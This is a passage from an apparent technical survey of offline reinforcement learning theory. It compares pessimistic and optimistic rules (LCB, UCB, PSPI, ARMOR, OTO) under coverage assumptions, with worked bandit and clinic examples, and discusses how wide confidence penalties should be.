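$$J(\pi)-f(s_0,\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[\mathcal T^\pi f-f\right] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C^\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\right]} \le \frac{\sqrt{2C^\pi\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$$

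The equality adds up the Bellman errors along the path of π, as in the analysis of PEVI. The first inequality uses coverage to replace an average over that path with an average over the data. The last holds with high probability because every function in the version space has a small Bellman error on the data. Substituting the threshold, and taking π to be the best policy, gives a loss of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

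This guarantee relies on single-policy coverage and does not depend on the number of states. The method needs on the order of C\*log(|ℱ||Π|/δ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) records to bring the loss down to ε (here the target loss, not the threshold), which is a factor of 1/(1−γ) more than the best tabular rate. With the numbers above and C\* = 2, the bound on the loss is 13, which is useless because the loss can never exceed 10. With 100 million records, the bound is 1.3.

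Xie, Cheng and colleagues also replace C\* with a smaller quantity, the largest ratio of a function's mean squared Bellman error along the best path to its mean squared Bellman error in the data. This ratio can be finite even if C\* is infinite. In the earlier example with linear features, half the patients received one drug, half received the other, and nobody received the combination. If the combination is best, C\* is infinite but the new ratio is at most 1, because any linear function that is accurate for each drug alone is also accurate for the combination.

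If the doctors' own policy belongs to Π, its coverage ratio is 1. The learned policy is then no worse than the doctors', up to statistical error, however little of the problem they explored. For linear functions, the method needs about 1/d as many records as PEVI's original guarantee requires, provided there are few actions.

### The shape of the set

A confidence level does not determine a confidence set. Many sets contain the truth with probability 1−δ, and they can lead to different policies. Li, Ma and Srebro studied this choice for linear contextual bandits, in which the average reward is φ(s, a)ᵀθ\* for known features φ and an unknown vector θ\* of d coefficients. Let θ̂ be the least-squares estimate and Σ the average of φφᵀ over the records. They consider the sets

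$$\Theta_p = \left\{\theta : \left\|\Sigma^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\right\|_p \le d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(d/\delta)}{N}}\right\}$$

for every p ≥ 1. The ℓp norm of a vector is (Σ|v_i|^p)^{1/p}, so the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest coordinate. Multiplying by Σ^{1/2} puts the estimation errors of all d coordinates on the same scale. Θ₂ is then a ball and Θ_∞ a cube. Each set gives a learning rule that picks the policy with the best worst-case value over the set. The ℓ2 rule is Bellman-consistent pessimism for this problem, while the ℓ∞ rule becomes the LCB algorithm when every state-action pair has its own feature.

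With probability at least 1−δ, the loss of the ℓp rule is at most

$$d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(d/\delta)}{N}}\ \|v\|_q, \qquad v = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))\right], \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The vector v measures how badly the data cover the best policy in each direction. Since ‖v‖₁ ≤ d^{1/p}‖v‖_q, the bound for the ℓ∞ rule is never worse than the others. If v is spread equally over all the axes, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds are the same. If v points along one axis and d = 100, the ℓ∞ bound is a tenth of the ℓ2 bound, and the ℓ2 rule would need a hundred times as much data to match it.

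Part of this advantage comes from how the sets are built, since the ball here is just large enough to contain the whole cube. A fairer comparison uses the smallest ball with the right confidence level. With normal noise of variance 1, d = 100, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that ball has a radius of 0.11. The cube extends 0.035 from its center along each axis, about a third as far as the ball, and 0.35 toward a corner, about three times as far. Neither shape is clearly better at this d. With 10,000 features, however, the cube is narrower than the ball by a factor of 22 along an axis and wider by a factor of only 4.5 toward a corner. The cube's advantage grows like √d and its disadvantage only like √(log d), a factor that the theory leaves out.

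For each q, Li, Ma and Srebro proved that every algorithm has a worst-case average loss of at least a constant times d^{1/p}Λ/√N over the class of problems with ‖v‖_q ≤ Λ, when Λ and N are large enough. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithms, so each ℓp rule is minimax optimal for its own class, up to the same factors. Only the ℓ∞ rule is optimal for all the classes at once, a property they call *adaptive* minimax optimality. For every finite p, they constructed a problem with ‖v‖₁ ≤ Λ where the ℓp rule has at least a 1/4 chance of losing on the order of d^{1/p}Λ/√N, although the best rate for that class is Λ/√N. A single direction determines how hard this problem is, but the ℓp set allows the error of all d directions to be concentrated in that direction.

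The ℓ∞ rule still isn't right for every linear problem, because the axes of the cube depend on how the analyst wrote down the features. Rotating the features leaves the problem unchanged but can change ‖v‖₁ by a factor of up to √d, and only the ℓ2 rule is unaffected. In simulations with 100 features, the quantity in the ℓ∞ bound was much smaller than its ℓ2 counterpart when the true coefficients lay along an axis, but about the same after a random rotation. The classes based on ‖v‖₁ also don't give the faster rates for C\* below 2, so the rate for expert data is √(S/N) instead of S/N.

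### When realizability is not enough

Theorists have tried to do without completeness because it is an awkward assumption. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that this is impossible in general, even with uniform coverage, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They constructed problems with two actions, a uniform coverage ratio of at most 16, and a class of two functions that contains Q^π for every policy. Any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^{1/3} records loses at least a constant fraction of the maximum value on one of these problems. Sixty yes-or-no facts about each patient give 2^60 states, so S^{1/3} is about a million, and each further fact raises it by 26%.

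The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. The dataset includes states that no policy can reach. These states are irrelevant to the decision, but the learner cannot tell them apart from the reachable ones, and together they hide how the reachable part of the environment works. Extra data can therefore confuse the learner, and the coverage ratio does not account for this because it only penalizes missing data.

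If a clinic's records come from real patients, every recorded state is reachable. Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for this kind of data, which is generated by policies. The number of records must still be at least of the order of the smallest of S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32} and 2^{1/(1−γ)}, where C is the allowed coverage ratio. The difficulty in this case comes from states that are common in the data at some steps but rarely reachable at others.

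One way around these results is to assume a second function class that contains the ratio d\*(s, a)/μ(s, a) of the best policy's visit frequency to the data's. Jiang and Xie describe a method by Zhan and colleagues that needs only this class, a class containing the best policy's value function, and single-policy coverage. But the sample size it needs grows like 1/ε⁶, where ε is the loss, so halving the loss takes 64 times the data. Faster rates usually need further assumptions.

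### Knowing only the best value function

Bellman-consistent pessimism assumes that ℱ contains the value function of every policy in Π. Many practical algorithms, such as Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), approximate only Q\*. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that single-policy coverage is not enough when the class is only assumed to contain Q\* and be Bellman complete.

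Their counterexample can be described as a clinic where patients receive drug u or drug v at the first visit. One drug has an average reward of 1/2 and the other 1/2 + Δ. The slightly better drug eventually leads to condition B, where the standard treatment z yields a reward of 1. The other leads to condition A, where z yields 0. Condition A has two other treatments, one that would yield 1 and one that would yield −2, but the doctors never tried either. A clinic that knew every treatment's reward could earn 1 in both conditions, so the drugs differ by only Δ under Q\*. A clinic that has only the records should use z in both conditions, and choosing the wrong drug then reduces its expected reward by 1 + Δ.

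The best policy is well covered, with C\* at most 2, and ℱ has only four functions. But the clinic has only two ways to learn from the records which drug leads to condition B. It can compare the drugs' immediate rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² records. Or it can link each drug to a condition through the intermediate states between them, but there are so many of these states that the same one is unlikely to appear in both a record of a drug and a record of a condition until there are about √S records. The function class doesn't help, because Q\* is 1 in every intermediate state. With Δ = 0.001 and 10¹² states, either method takes about a million records. The problem remains even if the data keep each patient's visits together. For H visits, the bound becomes the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², divided by a power of H.

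The learner here knows Q\* almost perfectly and still risks losing about 1, whereas a bandit learner that cannot distinguish two arms loses only the small gap between them. The counterexample does not apply to Bellman-consistent pessimism, but only because that method's assumptions exclude it. To satisfy them, the function class would have to include the value of always using z, which is 1 in some intermediate states and 0 in others. A class that covered every possible division of the states would have a size whose logarithm is proportional to S.

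Liu and colleagues also show that methods based on Q\* often apply pessimism in the wrong order. These methods find the function in the confidence set with the lowest optimal value, and then act as if it were true. Suppose only two functions remain for a choice between treatments x and y:

| Treatment | Value under function 1 | Value under function 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
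| y | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The best treatment earns 1 under function 1 and 0.51 under function 2. A method that picks the more pessimistic function therefore picks function 2 and chooses y, which loses 1 if function 1 is correct. A method that compares the treatments' worst cases instead chooses x, which loses at most 0.02.

For sequential problems, a confidence set for Q\* does not directly show how well an arbitrary policy performs. Liu and colleagues' algorithm therefore considers every environment whose Q\* lies in the set and chooses a random mixture of policies that limits the worst loss. It gives less weight to environments that conflict with the confidence set along their own best paths. The resulting bound has one term for the error in estimating Q\* and another for the difficulty of choosing a policy under the remaining uncertainty. Completeness controls only the first term. The second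 is small if, for example, the best action in every state beats the others by a clear margin, or if the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy. With such a penalty, they obtain a sample size proportional to 1/ε², where earlier work needed 1/ε⁴.

### Which methods are practical to compute

Most of these theorems bound the number of records needed, not the computing time. Taken literally, Bellman-consistent pessimism requires scoring every policy in Π separately, which is computationally infeasible for any realistic class. Xie, Cheng and colleagues therefore also propose pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI). It starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. In each round, it finds a function f that makes f(s₀, π) + λÊ(f, π) small, where λ is the weight on inconsistency with the data. It then shifts the policy's probabilities toward actions with high values under f.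 For each patient, the final policy picks one of the rounds at random and follows that round's policy throughout.

| Method | Loss shrinks like | Data needed to halve the loss | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI, linear Markov decision process | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | Efficient |
| Bellman-consistent pessimism | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | Searches all policies |
| PSPI, linear functions | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | Efficient |
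| PSPI, general functions | N^(−1/5) | 32 times | Efficient if the minimization is |

The slow rate for general functions comes from a trade-off in the number of rounds. More rounds bring the policy closer to the optimum of its pessimistic objective, but they also enlarge the set of policies the algorithm might produce, and the confidence bounds must cover all of them. Xie, Cheng and colleagues consider their estimate of that set's size conservative, so the true rate may be better.

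Li, Ma and Srebro analyze only the statistical performance of the ℓp rules, not their computation, though they expect an existing efficient algorithm for the ℓ2 rule to extend to the others. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues optimizes over mixtures of policies and all environments consistent with the confidence set, and its guarantee likewise covers only the number of records needed. Their paper also gives the first sample-size guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular case.

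With neural networks, even PSPI's minimization is difficult, because Ê itself contains a minimization with the opposite sign. Jiang and Xie report that the practical version of PSPI instead updates its value estimates one step at a time, as ordinary value iteration does. This breaks the guarantee, since the estimates for later visits are fixed before pessimism at the first visit can affect them.

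## Whether worst-case optimality singles out pessimism

The guarantees so far are all for pessimistic methods, and several have matching lower bounds. For bandits, however, minimax optimality alone doesn't show that pessimism is the right response to a fixed dataset. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in their setting, rules that favor rarely tried arms are also minimax optimal, as is choosing the arm with the highest average observed reward.

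### Optimistic rules with the same guarantee

Xiao and colleagues fix the number of pulls n_i of each of k arms in advance. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the noise is at most about as spread out as a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They study *index rules*, which choose

$$\hat a = \arg\max_i\left[\hat r_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}\right], \qquad -\beta \le \alpha \le \beta, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$$

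Setting α = −β gives the LCB algorithm, and α = 0 gives the highest-average rule. With α = β, the rule picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the standard optimistic rule of online learning.

Let n_min be the number of pulls of the least-sampled arm. For a suitable δ, every index rule has a worst-case average loss of at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

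and no algorithm can guarantee less than a constant times 1/√n_min. All the rules are therefore minimax optimal up to logarithms. The theorem even allows a different α for each arm, so a rule may be optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others.

The upper bound has a short proof. When the confidence intervals hold, each average is within β/√n_i of the true mean, and the adjustment moves it by at most another β/√n_i, so every index is within 2β/√n_min of its arm's true mean. Choosing the highest of several estimates that are each off by at most e loses at most 2e, so the rule loses at most 4β/√n_min. The direction of the adjustment doesn't affect this bound because the bound already allows every arm an error as large as that of the worst-estimated arm.

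The lower bound follows from the earlier argument about two bandits that look the same, where the bandits now differ only in the mean of the least-sampled arm. That arm's n_min pulls are too few to reliably detect a gap of about 1/√n_min. If m arms have about equally few pulls, the bound grows by a factor of √(log m), because noise is then likely to make some inferior arm look better than the best one.

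If n_min is 1, the theorem doesn't exclude any rule. The constant in the proof gives a lower bound of 1/13, and no rule can lose more than 1, so even a coin toss is minimax optimal up to a factor of 13. With larger n_min, the theorem excludes coin tosses but still doesn't distinguish LCB from UCB.

### Two arms with 10,000 pulls and one pull

These results seem to contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, who proved that choosing the arm with the highest average can fail badly where LCB succeeds. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, point out that the two papers take the worst case over different classes of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues limit C\*, so the best arm always has a reasonable share of the data. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of times each arm is pulled but let any arm be the best, including the one with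 the fewest pulls.

Suppose arm A has 10,000 pulls and a mean of 0.5, while arm B has one pull and a mean of either 0 or 1. The noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and δ = 0.05. LCB chooses B only if B's single outcome is at least 2.69 above A's average. UCB chooses B unless that outcome is more than 2.69 below A's average.

| Rule | Average loss if A is better | Average loss if B is better |
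|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.0004 | 0.49 |
| Highest average | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB | 0.49 | 0.0004 |

No rule can keep its loss below 0.15 on both problems. Choosing the highest average is the best rule for this pair, and the other two rules are about three times worse. All three are optimal under a definition that ignores constants.

If the class is limited to problems with C\* of at most 2, it includes the problem where A is better (C\* = 1.0001) but not the one where B is better (C\* = 10,001). LCB then loses 0.0004, while choosing the arm with the highest average loses 0.15, and more pulls of A would not reduce that second loss. A class wide enough to include the problem where B is better would have √(C\*/N) = 1, which would make LCB's guarantee useless.

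LCB's advantage over UCB therefore comes from the restriction on the class. If the class contained only problems in which the rarely tried arm is best, UCB would beat LCB by the same margin. Defining the offline problem through C\*, as Chen and colleagues do for bandits, imposes this restriction before any algorithm is introduced.

### No rule is near-optimal on every problem

Online learning has a more demanding standard than worst-case optimality, dating back to Lai and Robbins in 1985. The standard excludes algorithms that do well on some problems only by neglecting others. To meet it, a single algorithm must come close, on every problem, to the best performance of any remaining algorithm.

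Xiao and colleagues tried to carry this standard over to fixed datasets. They kept every algorithm whose worst-case loss is within a factor c of the minimax value, and took the smallest loss among these algorithms on each problem as the benchmark. They then proved that no algorithm stays within a constant factor of the benchmark everywhere. With two arms and normal rewards, any algorithm's loss on some problem exceeds the benchmark by a factor of at least

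$$\frac{n_{\min}}{n_{\min}+4}\,\exp\left(\frac{b^2}{4}+\frac{b\sqrt{n_{\min}}}{4}\right)$$

where b is positive for large enough c and grows with it.

The proof uses rules that favor one arm. Such a rule chooses arm 1 if its average exceeds arm 2's by at least t, so a negative t favors arm 1 and a positive t favors arm 2. If t is close enough to zero, the rule stays within the allowed factor c. Consider two problems that mirror each other, with arm 1 better in the first and arm 2 better in the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on optimal hypothesis tests, implies that t = 0 minimizes the larger of the two losses. Every algorithm therefore does at least as badly as the highest-average rule on at least one of the problems, and a rule that favors the better arm does far better on that problem.

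Suppose each arm has 100 pulls and the means are 0.65 and 0.35. The rule that picks the arm with the highest average chooses wrongly 1.7% of the time and loses 0.005 on average. A rule that first adds 0.2 to the better arm's average loses only 0.00006, which is 83 times less. If it adds 0.2 to the worse arm's average, it loses 0.07. Over all pairs of means, the largest average loss of the rule that adds 0.2 is about four times that of the highest-average rule. Optimality results stated "up to a constant" do not reflect this difference.

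The theorem compares losses by their ratio, which can be large even when both losses are tiny. With 100 pulls of each arm, the proof sets the means to 1 and 0. For the same lean, the ratio is then about 71,000, but both losses are below one in a trillion. As the number of pulls increases, the ratio grows without limit while both losses approach zero. The theorem also isn't specific to pessimism, because LCB, UCB and picking the highest average all make the same choice when the two arms have equal numbers of pulls.

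### Where each rule wins

No rule does best on every instance, but some may do best more often than others. LCB's bound is small if the data cover at least one good arm. Xiao and colleagues derived a bound for UCB that depends on the penalties of the inferior arms. This bound is small only if there is a good arm for which the data cover *every* worse arm, because an optimistic rule could choose any bad arm that is poorly covered.

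The second condition is harder to meet when there are many arms. Suppose m of the k arms have unlimited data, the others have one pull each, and every choice of the m arms is equally likely. LCB then has the smaller bound unless the m well-sampled arms are exactly the m worst. The probability of that exception is 1 in 2 for two arms with one well sampled, but 1 in 252 for ten arms with five well sampled.

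This argument compares upper bounds, which may not reflect actual losses, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. In the first set, 100 arms had means spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each result was an average over 500 runs.

| How the data were distributed | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 30% on the best arm, the rest spread evenly | LCB |
| 30% on the 10th-best arm, the rest spread evenly | LCB |
| Very little on the best arm, the rest spread evenly | UCB |
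| Very little on each of the ten best arms, the rest spread evenly | UCB |

With two arms, they fixed the counts at 10 and 5, and then at 100 and 10, and varied the difference between the means from −1 to 1. LCB and UCB were each best in half the cases. In a final experiment, they pulled a random half or quarter of the arms 100 times each, generating up to 10,000 problems for each number of arms. The share of problems in which LCB was the best of the three rules quickly approached 1 as the number of arms increased.

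These frequencies depend on how the data are simulated. If the well-sampled arms are picked at random, how often the behavior policy chooses an arm is unrelated to how good the arm is. If doctors prescribe better treatments more often, the case for LCB is even stronger. The case is weaker if the best treatment is new, because most of the records are then of worse treatments.

### A worst case with weights

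To separate the rules without assuming how often each kind of problem occurs, Xiao and colleagues changed the worst case itself. They divide the loss on each problem by a measure of how difficult the problem is:

$$\sup_\theta \frac{\text{average loss on problem } \theta}{\mathcal{E}^*(\theta)}$$

The difficulty ℰ\*(θ) is the smallest average error that an estimator can achieve for the best arm's mean when told which arm is best, considering only estimators that are minimax optimal up to a constant factor. Without that restriction, an estimator that always returned 0.7 would make the difficulty zero for every problem with a best mean of 0.7. Xiao and colleagues proved that ℰ\*(θ) is within constant factors of 1/√n(a\*), where n(a\*) is the number of pulls of the best arm.

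LCB's weighted worst case is at most a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of pulls and the constant may depend on the number of arms. Every rule's weighted worst case is at least some positive constant. The best arm has at least n_min pulls, so the difficulty is at most about 1/√n_min, and by the earlier lower bound every rule loses on the order of 1/√n_min on some instance. LCB is therefore within a factor of about √(log n) of optimal.

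The highest-average rule and UCB both fail this test. In the counterexample, the arms' means differ by 0.1, and the inferior arm has only one pull while the number of pulls of the best arm grows. However large the dataset is, UCB loses at least 0.05 and the highest-average rule at least 0.046. The difficulty shrinks toward zero, so both ratios grow without limit.

In the example with 10,000 pulls and one, the difficulty is about 0.01 if A is better and about 1 if B is better. The weighted losses are then:

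| Rule | A is better | B is better | Weighted worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Highest average | 15 | 0.15 | 15 |
| UCB | 49 | 0.0004 | 49 |

### What could justify the weights

The difficulty measure is suspiciously close to LCB's own error bound. When the intervals hold, LCB loses at most twice the best arm's penalty, and that penalty is proportional to 1/√n(a\*), the weight used in the criterion. The criterion therefore nearly divides LCB's loss by LCB's guarantee. The optimality result for PEVI similarly divides the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so it discounts large losses where the data cover that path poorly.

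An opposite set of weights would favor optimism. When its intervals hold, UCB loses at most twice the penalty of the arm it chooses, and so at most twice the largest penalty among the inferior arms. Dividing losses by that largest penalty instead would give less weight to large losses where some inferior arm is poorly covered. In the example, this would swap the weights for the two cases, lowering UCB's weighted worst case to 0.49 and raising LCB's to 49.

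The statistics do not determine which of these weightings is right, so the choice needs some other justification. One candidate is adaptivity. A rule that keeps the weighted loss bounded loses at most a constant times 1/√n(a\*) on every problem, so it is near-optimal simultaneously for every class of the form "the best arm has at least m pulls", without requiring m as an input. Rashidinejad and colleagues sought the same kind of adaptivity to an unknown C\*. But this argument still groups problems by how well the data cover the best arm, and that grouping is what needs justifying.

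Choosing the best arm is easier than learning its value, so an algorithm can sometimes find an arm the data barely cover. If the data show that 99 treatments are poor and contain one record of the hundredth, UCB picks the hundredth without knowing its value. This weakens another candidate reason to prefer pessimism, that nobody can be expected to find such an arm. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) calls single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption for accurately learning the optimal value, but that is the harder task.

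The most persuasive reason for pessimism is empirical. People who generate data usually try to choose well, and, as Buckman and colleagues argued, most realistic problems have more bad options than good ones. Both facts make the data more likely to cover some good option than to cover all the bad ones. This is a reasonable belief about most datasets, but it depends on where datasets come from, so no theorem about confidence intervals can establish it. Xiao and colleagues are similarly cautious, describing their result as only a characterization of pessimism, which helps when the data contain enough information to predict the optimal value.

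An analyst who has such a belief can use it directly as a prior. In the two-arm example, a rule that minimizes the average loss under even odds would choose the arm with the higher average and lose 0.15 on average, while LCB and UCB would each lose 0.25. LCB with δ = 0.05 is the best rule only if the odds are about 15 to 1 that B is the worse arm. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) takes this approach for linear bandits. Its algorithm, designed to minimize the average loss under the prior, had tighter guarantees and did better in experiments than maximizing lower confidence bounds, the method used in most earlier Bayesian work on offline bandits.

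### Guaranteed return and worst-case regret

LCB maximizes the reward it can guarantee, but the theorems are about its regret. In a known environment, this makes no difference, because the best policy's value is fixed and a higher return means lower regret. Jiang and Xie point out that the two goals differ once a method considers the worst case over several possible environments, because the best policy's value then varies between environments.

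Suppose two arms have confidence intervals with the same center but different widths. Arm 1's mean lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and arm 2's between 0.20 and 0.80. LCB chooses arm 1 because its lower bound is higher. The worst-case regret of that choice is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, and choosing arm 2 has the same worst-case regret, 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. Tossing a coin between the arms reduces it to 0.175, because the coin picks the worse arm only half the time. But the coin toss guarantees an average reward of only 0.325, compared with 0.45 for arm 1.

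If arm 2's interval moves up by 0.05, the two goals lead to different choices. Arm 1 still has the higher guarantee, but its worst-case regret is now 0.40, compared with 0.30 for arm 2. With two arms and intervals centered on the averages, the single arm with the smaller worst-case regret is always the one with the higher average. A clinic that must choose one of two treatments and wants to minimize its worst-case regret would therefore ignore the widths of the intervals.

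This makes the results of Xiao and colleagues less surprising, because they evaluated LCB by its worst-case regret, which it was not built to minimize. Jiang and Xie recommend analyzing an algorithm under the performance measure it uses, and call that measure a design choice that should reflect the user's preferences. Outside statistics, guaranteed return has support in decision theorists' axioms for choosing the option with the best worst case, which a later section examines.

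### Comparing with a reference policy

A clinic that already has a treatment policy may care less about the best possible policy than about not doing worse than now. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build this goal into the objective. Their method, ARMOR, takes a reference policy π_ref and a set 𝓜 of environments that fit the data, and chooses

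$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M}\left[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The learned policy is never worse than the reference if 𝓜 contains the true environment. The reference scores 0 in every environment, so the highest-scoring policy scores at least 0, and its true advantage is at least its score. This argument holds without coverage and even if 𝓜 is much larger than necessary.

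Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, where the learner starts in the middle. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost cell and 1 in the rightmost, but the data contain only moves to the left. Ordinary pessimistic methods learn to go left. If the reference policy goes right, ARMOR also learns to go right, because some environments that fit the data have a large reward on the right, and in those a policy that went left would do worse than the reference policy.

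Pessimism can look like optimism when it is measured against a different reference. In the bandit with 10,000 pulls of arm A and one of arm B, suppose the reference is B, perhaps because the clinic has just adopted it. Switching to A is safe only if A's lower confidence bound exceeds B's upper bound, so the clinic keeps B unless B's single outcome was terrible. UCB would do almost exactly the same. If the reference is A, the same method almost always keeps A, as LCB would.

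ARMOR can also compete with any policy the data cover well if the set 𝓜 is well chosen and the data also cover the reference policy. Using the behavior policy as the reference meets the second condition.

### When the behavior policy is the right benchmark

Sentenac and colleagues argue that a new policy should be compared with the behavior policy because it is often the one currently in use. In a bandit, the behavior policy's value is the average of the arms' means, weighted by their shares of the data. LCB comes close to this value without any assumption about coverage. The score of its chosen arm is at least the weighted average of all the scores, and each score is within 2β/√n_i of the arm's true mean. When the intervals hold, the loss against the behavior policy is therefore at most

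$$\frac{2\beta\sum_i\sqrt{n_i}}{n} \le 2\beta\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

LCB's bound depends on the total number of pulls n, not on n_min, the number of pulls of the least-sampled arm. Sentenac and colleagues proved that UCB's worst-case loss against the behavior policy is still of order 1/√n_min, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with 10,000 pulls of one arm and one pull of B, LCB's bound is 0.055, while UCB loses 0.49 if B is the worse arm.

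Here pessimism has a justification independent of its own error bound, since organizations have obvious reasons to avoid replacing a working policy with a worse one. But the benchmark alone doesn't single out pessimism, because a clinic that continued its old policy would lose nothing against it, though it would also learn nothing. LCB is appealing because it nearly matches the old policy in the worst case and can do much better when the data reveal a good arm.

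The argument also depends on how long the clinic will use the policy and whether it can learn from the outcomes. Sentenac and colleagues study a learner that starts with a fixed dataset and then makes T further decisions, observing each outcome. The purely offline problem is T = 1. As T grows, LCB's total loss against the best arm can grow in proportion to T, because it may never try an arm with little data in the original dataset. UCB's loss grows only like √(kT), because it soon has enough data to estimate the arms it tries by mistake.

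The OTO algorithm switches between UCB and LCB. It keeps an exploration budget, which is a conservative estimate of how far its total reward will stay above a safe level based on LCB's initial guarantee. OTO plays the UCB arm when the budget is positive and the LCB arm otherwise. A parameter sets how much reward it may risk.

In one simulation, the offline data contained 200 pulls of each of ten arms with mean 0.5 and no pulls of ten others. When the unsampled arms all had mean 0.25, LCB did better than UCB. When one of them had mean 0.75, LCB still did better over 200 decisions, but UCB did better over 2,000. Sentenac and colleagues found the same pattern when they used advertising data to choose among models that predict clicks. When the candidates included a better model than the current one, LCB did better over 3,000 decisions and UCB did better over 300,000. When the current model was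 already the best, LCB did better over both horizons, though by less over the longer one. With moderate settings of its parameter, OTO came close to the better of the two in each case.

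## How wide the penalty should be

A clinic that has settled on lower confidence bounds still has to choose how much to subtract. For a bandit, the Hoeffding penalty of arm a is

$$b(a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(a)}}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2}}$$

The penalty shrinks as the record count N(a) increases. It grows very slowly with the number of arms and the confidence level, because both appear inside the logarithm. The remaining constants, both equal to 2 here, come from the inequality used to derive the intervals and are far larger in other theorems.

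The penalty varies between arms only because their counts differ. Subtracting the same penalty from every arm would leave the ranking unchanged, so the LCB algorithm would pick the arm with the highest average. The multiplier β determines how much differences in the counts matter compared with differences in the averages.

Buckman and colleagues tested penalties that ignore the counts. Their *proximal* methods penalize a policy for departing from the behavior policy, and the penalty is the same however many records there are. On a small grid-shaped test problem, they used a policy that acted at random half the time to collect datasets ranging from one record to 200,000. As the dataset grew, a count-based penalty led to nearly optimal policies, but the proximal one did not, because it remained even when the data described the environment exactly.

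### Why theorists set δ = 1/N

A fixed δ is enough for a high-probability bound, but not for a bound on the average loss that shrinks to zero. The bandit proof bounds the average loss by the sum of 2√(C\* log(2|𝒜|/δ)/N), which comes from the intervals, and 2δ, which covers the datasets where something fails. With ten arms, C\* = 4 and N = 10,000, the sum varies with δ as follows:

| δ | From the intervals | From failures | Total |
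|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.198 |
| 0.0034 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.125 |
| 1/N = 0.0001 | 0.140 | 0.0002 | 0.140 |
| 1/N² | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |

With δ = 0.05, the total would never fall below 0.1. The best δ here is about 0.0034, but it depends on C\*, which the clinic doesn't know. Setting δ = 1/N instead makes the bound only 12% larger.

This choice makes the multiplier grow like √(log N). With ten arms, β rises from 2.2 at N = 1,000 to 2.9 at N = 1,000,000, while 1/√N falls by a factor of 32. The penalty for an arm with a constant share of the records therefore falls by a factor of 24.

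An arm that receives no new records becomes slightly less attractive as the others gain data. If it stays at 40 pulls, its penalty rises from 0.35 to 0.46 over the same range.

### Why the clinic does not need to know C\*

The algorithm computes the penalty from each arm's actual pull count, which the clinic can see without knowing which arm is best. The formula does not contain C\*, which the proof uses only to show that the best arm probably has at least N/(2C\*) pulls.

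With ten arms, N = 10,000 and δ = 1/N, the multiplier is 2.47. When the intervals hold, the LCB algorithm loses at most 0.07 if the best arm has 5,000 pulls and at most 0.49 if it has 100. The algorithm is the same in both cases, which is why Jiang and Xie can present pessimism as a method for an arbitrary dataset.

Because the penalty depends on the counts, the clinic doesn't have to guess C\*. It would have to if it used the simpler rule of discarding every arm with fewer than N/(2C\*) pulls and choosing the arm with the highest average among the rest. If it guessed too low, it might discard the best arm, and if it guessed too high, it would keep arms with unreliable averages.

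### Multiplying a valid penalty by a constant

Suppose b is wide enough for all the intervals to hold, but the algorithm subtracts c·b instead, for some c ≥ 0. The four-line proof for bandits then becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
r(a^*) &\le \hat r(a^*) + b(a^*) \\
&= \left[\hat r(a^*) - c\,b(a^*)\right] + (1+c)\,b(a^*) \\
&\le \left[\hat r(\hat a) - c\,b(\hat a)\right] + (1+c)\,b(a^*) \\
&\le r(\hat a) + (1-c)\,b(\hat a) + (1+c)\,b(a^*)
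\end{aligned}$$

so the loss is at most (1+c)·b(a\*) + (1−c)·b(â). The bound of Buckman and colleagues for partial pessimism has the same form for c between 0 and 1, but uses the largest uncertainty of any policy in place of the chosen arm's. The table shows the bound when the best arm's penalty is 0.05.

| c | Bound on the loss | If b(â) = 0.40 | If b(â) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b(a\*) + b(â) | 0.45 | 0.06 |
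| 0.5 | 1.5b(a\*) + 0.5b(â) | 0.275 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2b(a\*) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3b(a\*) − b(â) | Impossible | 0.14 |

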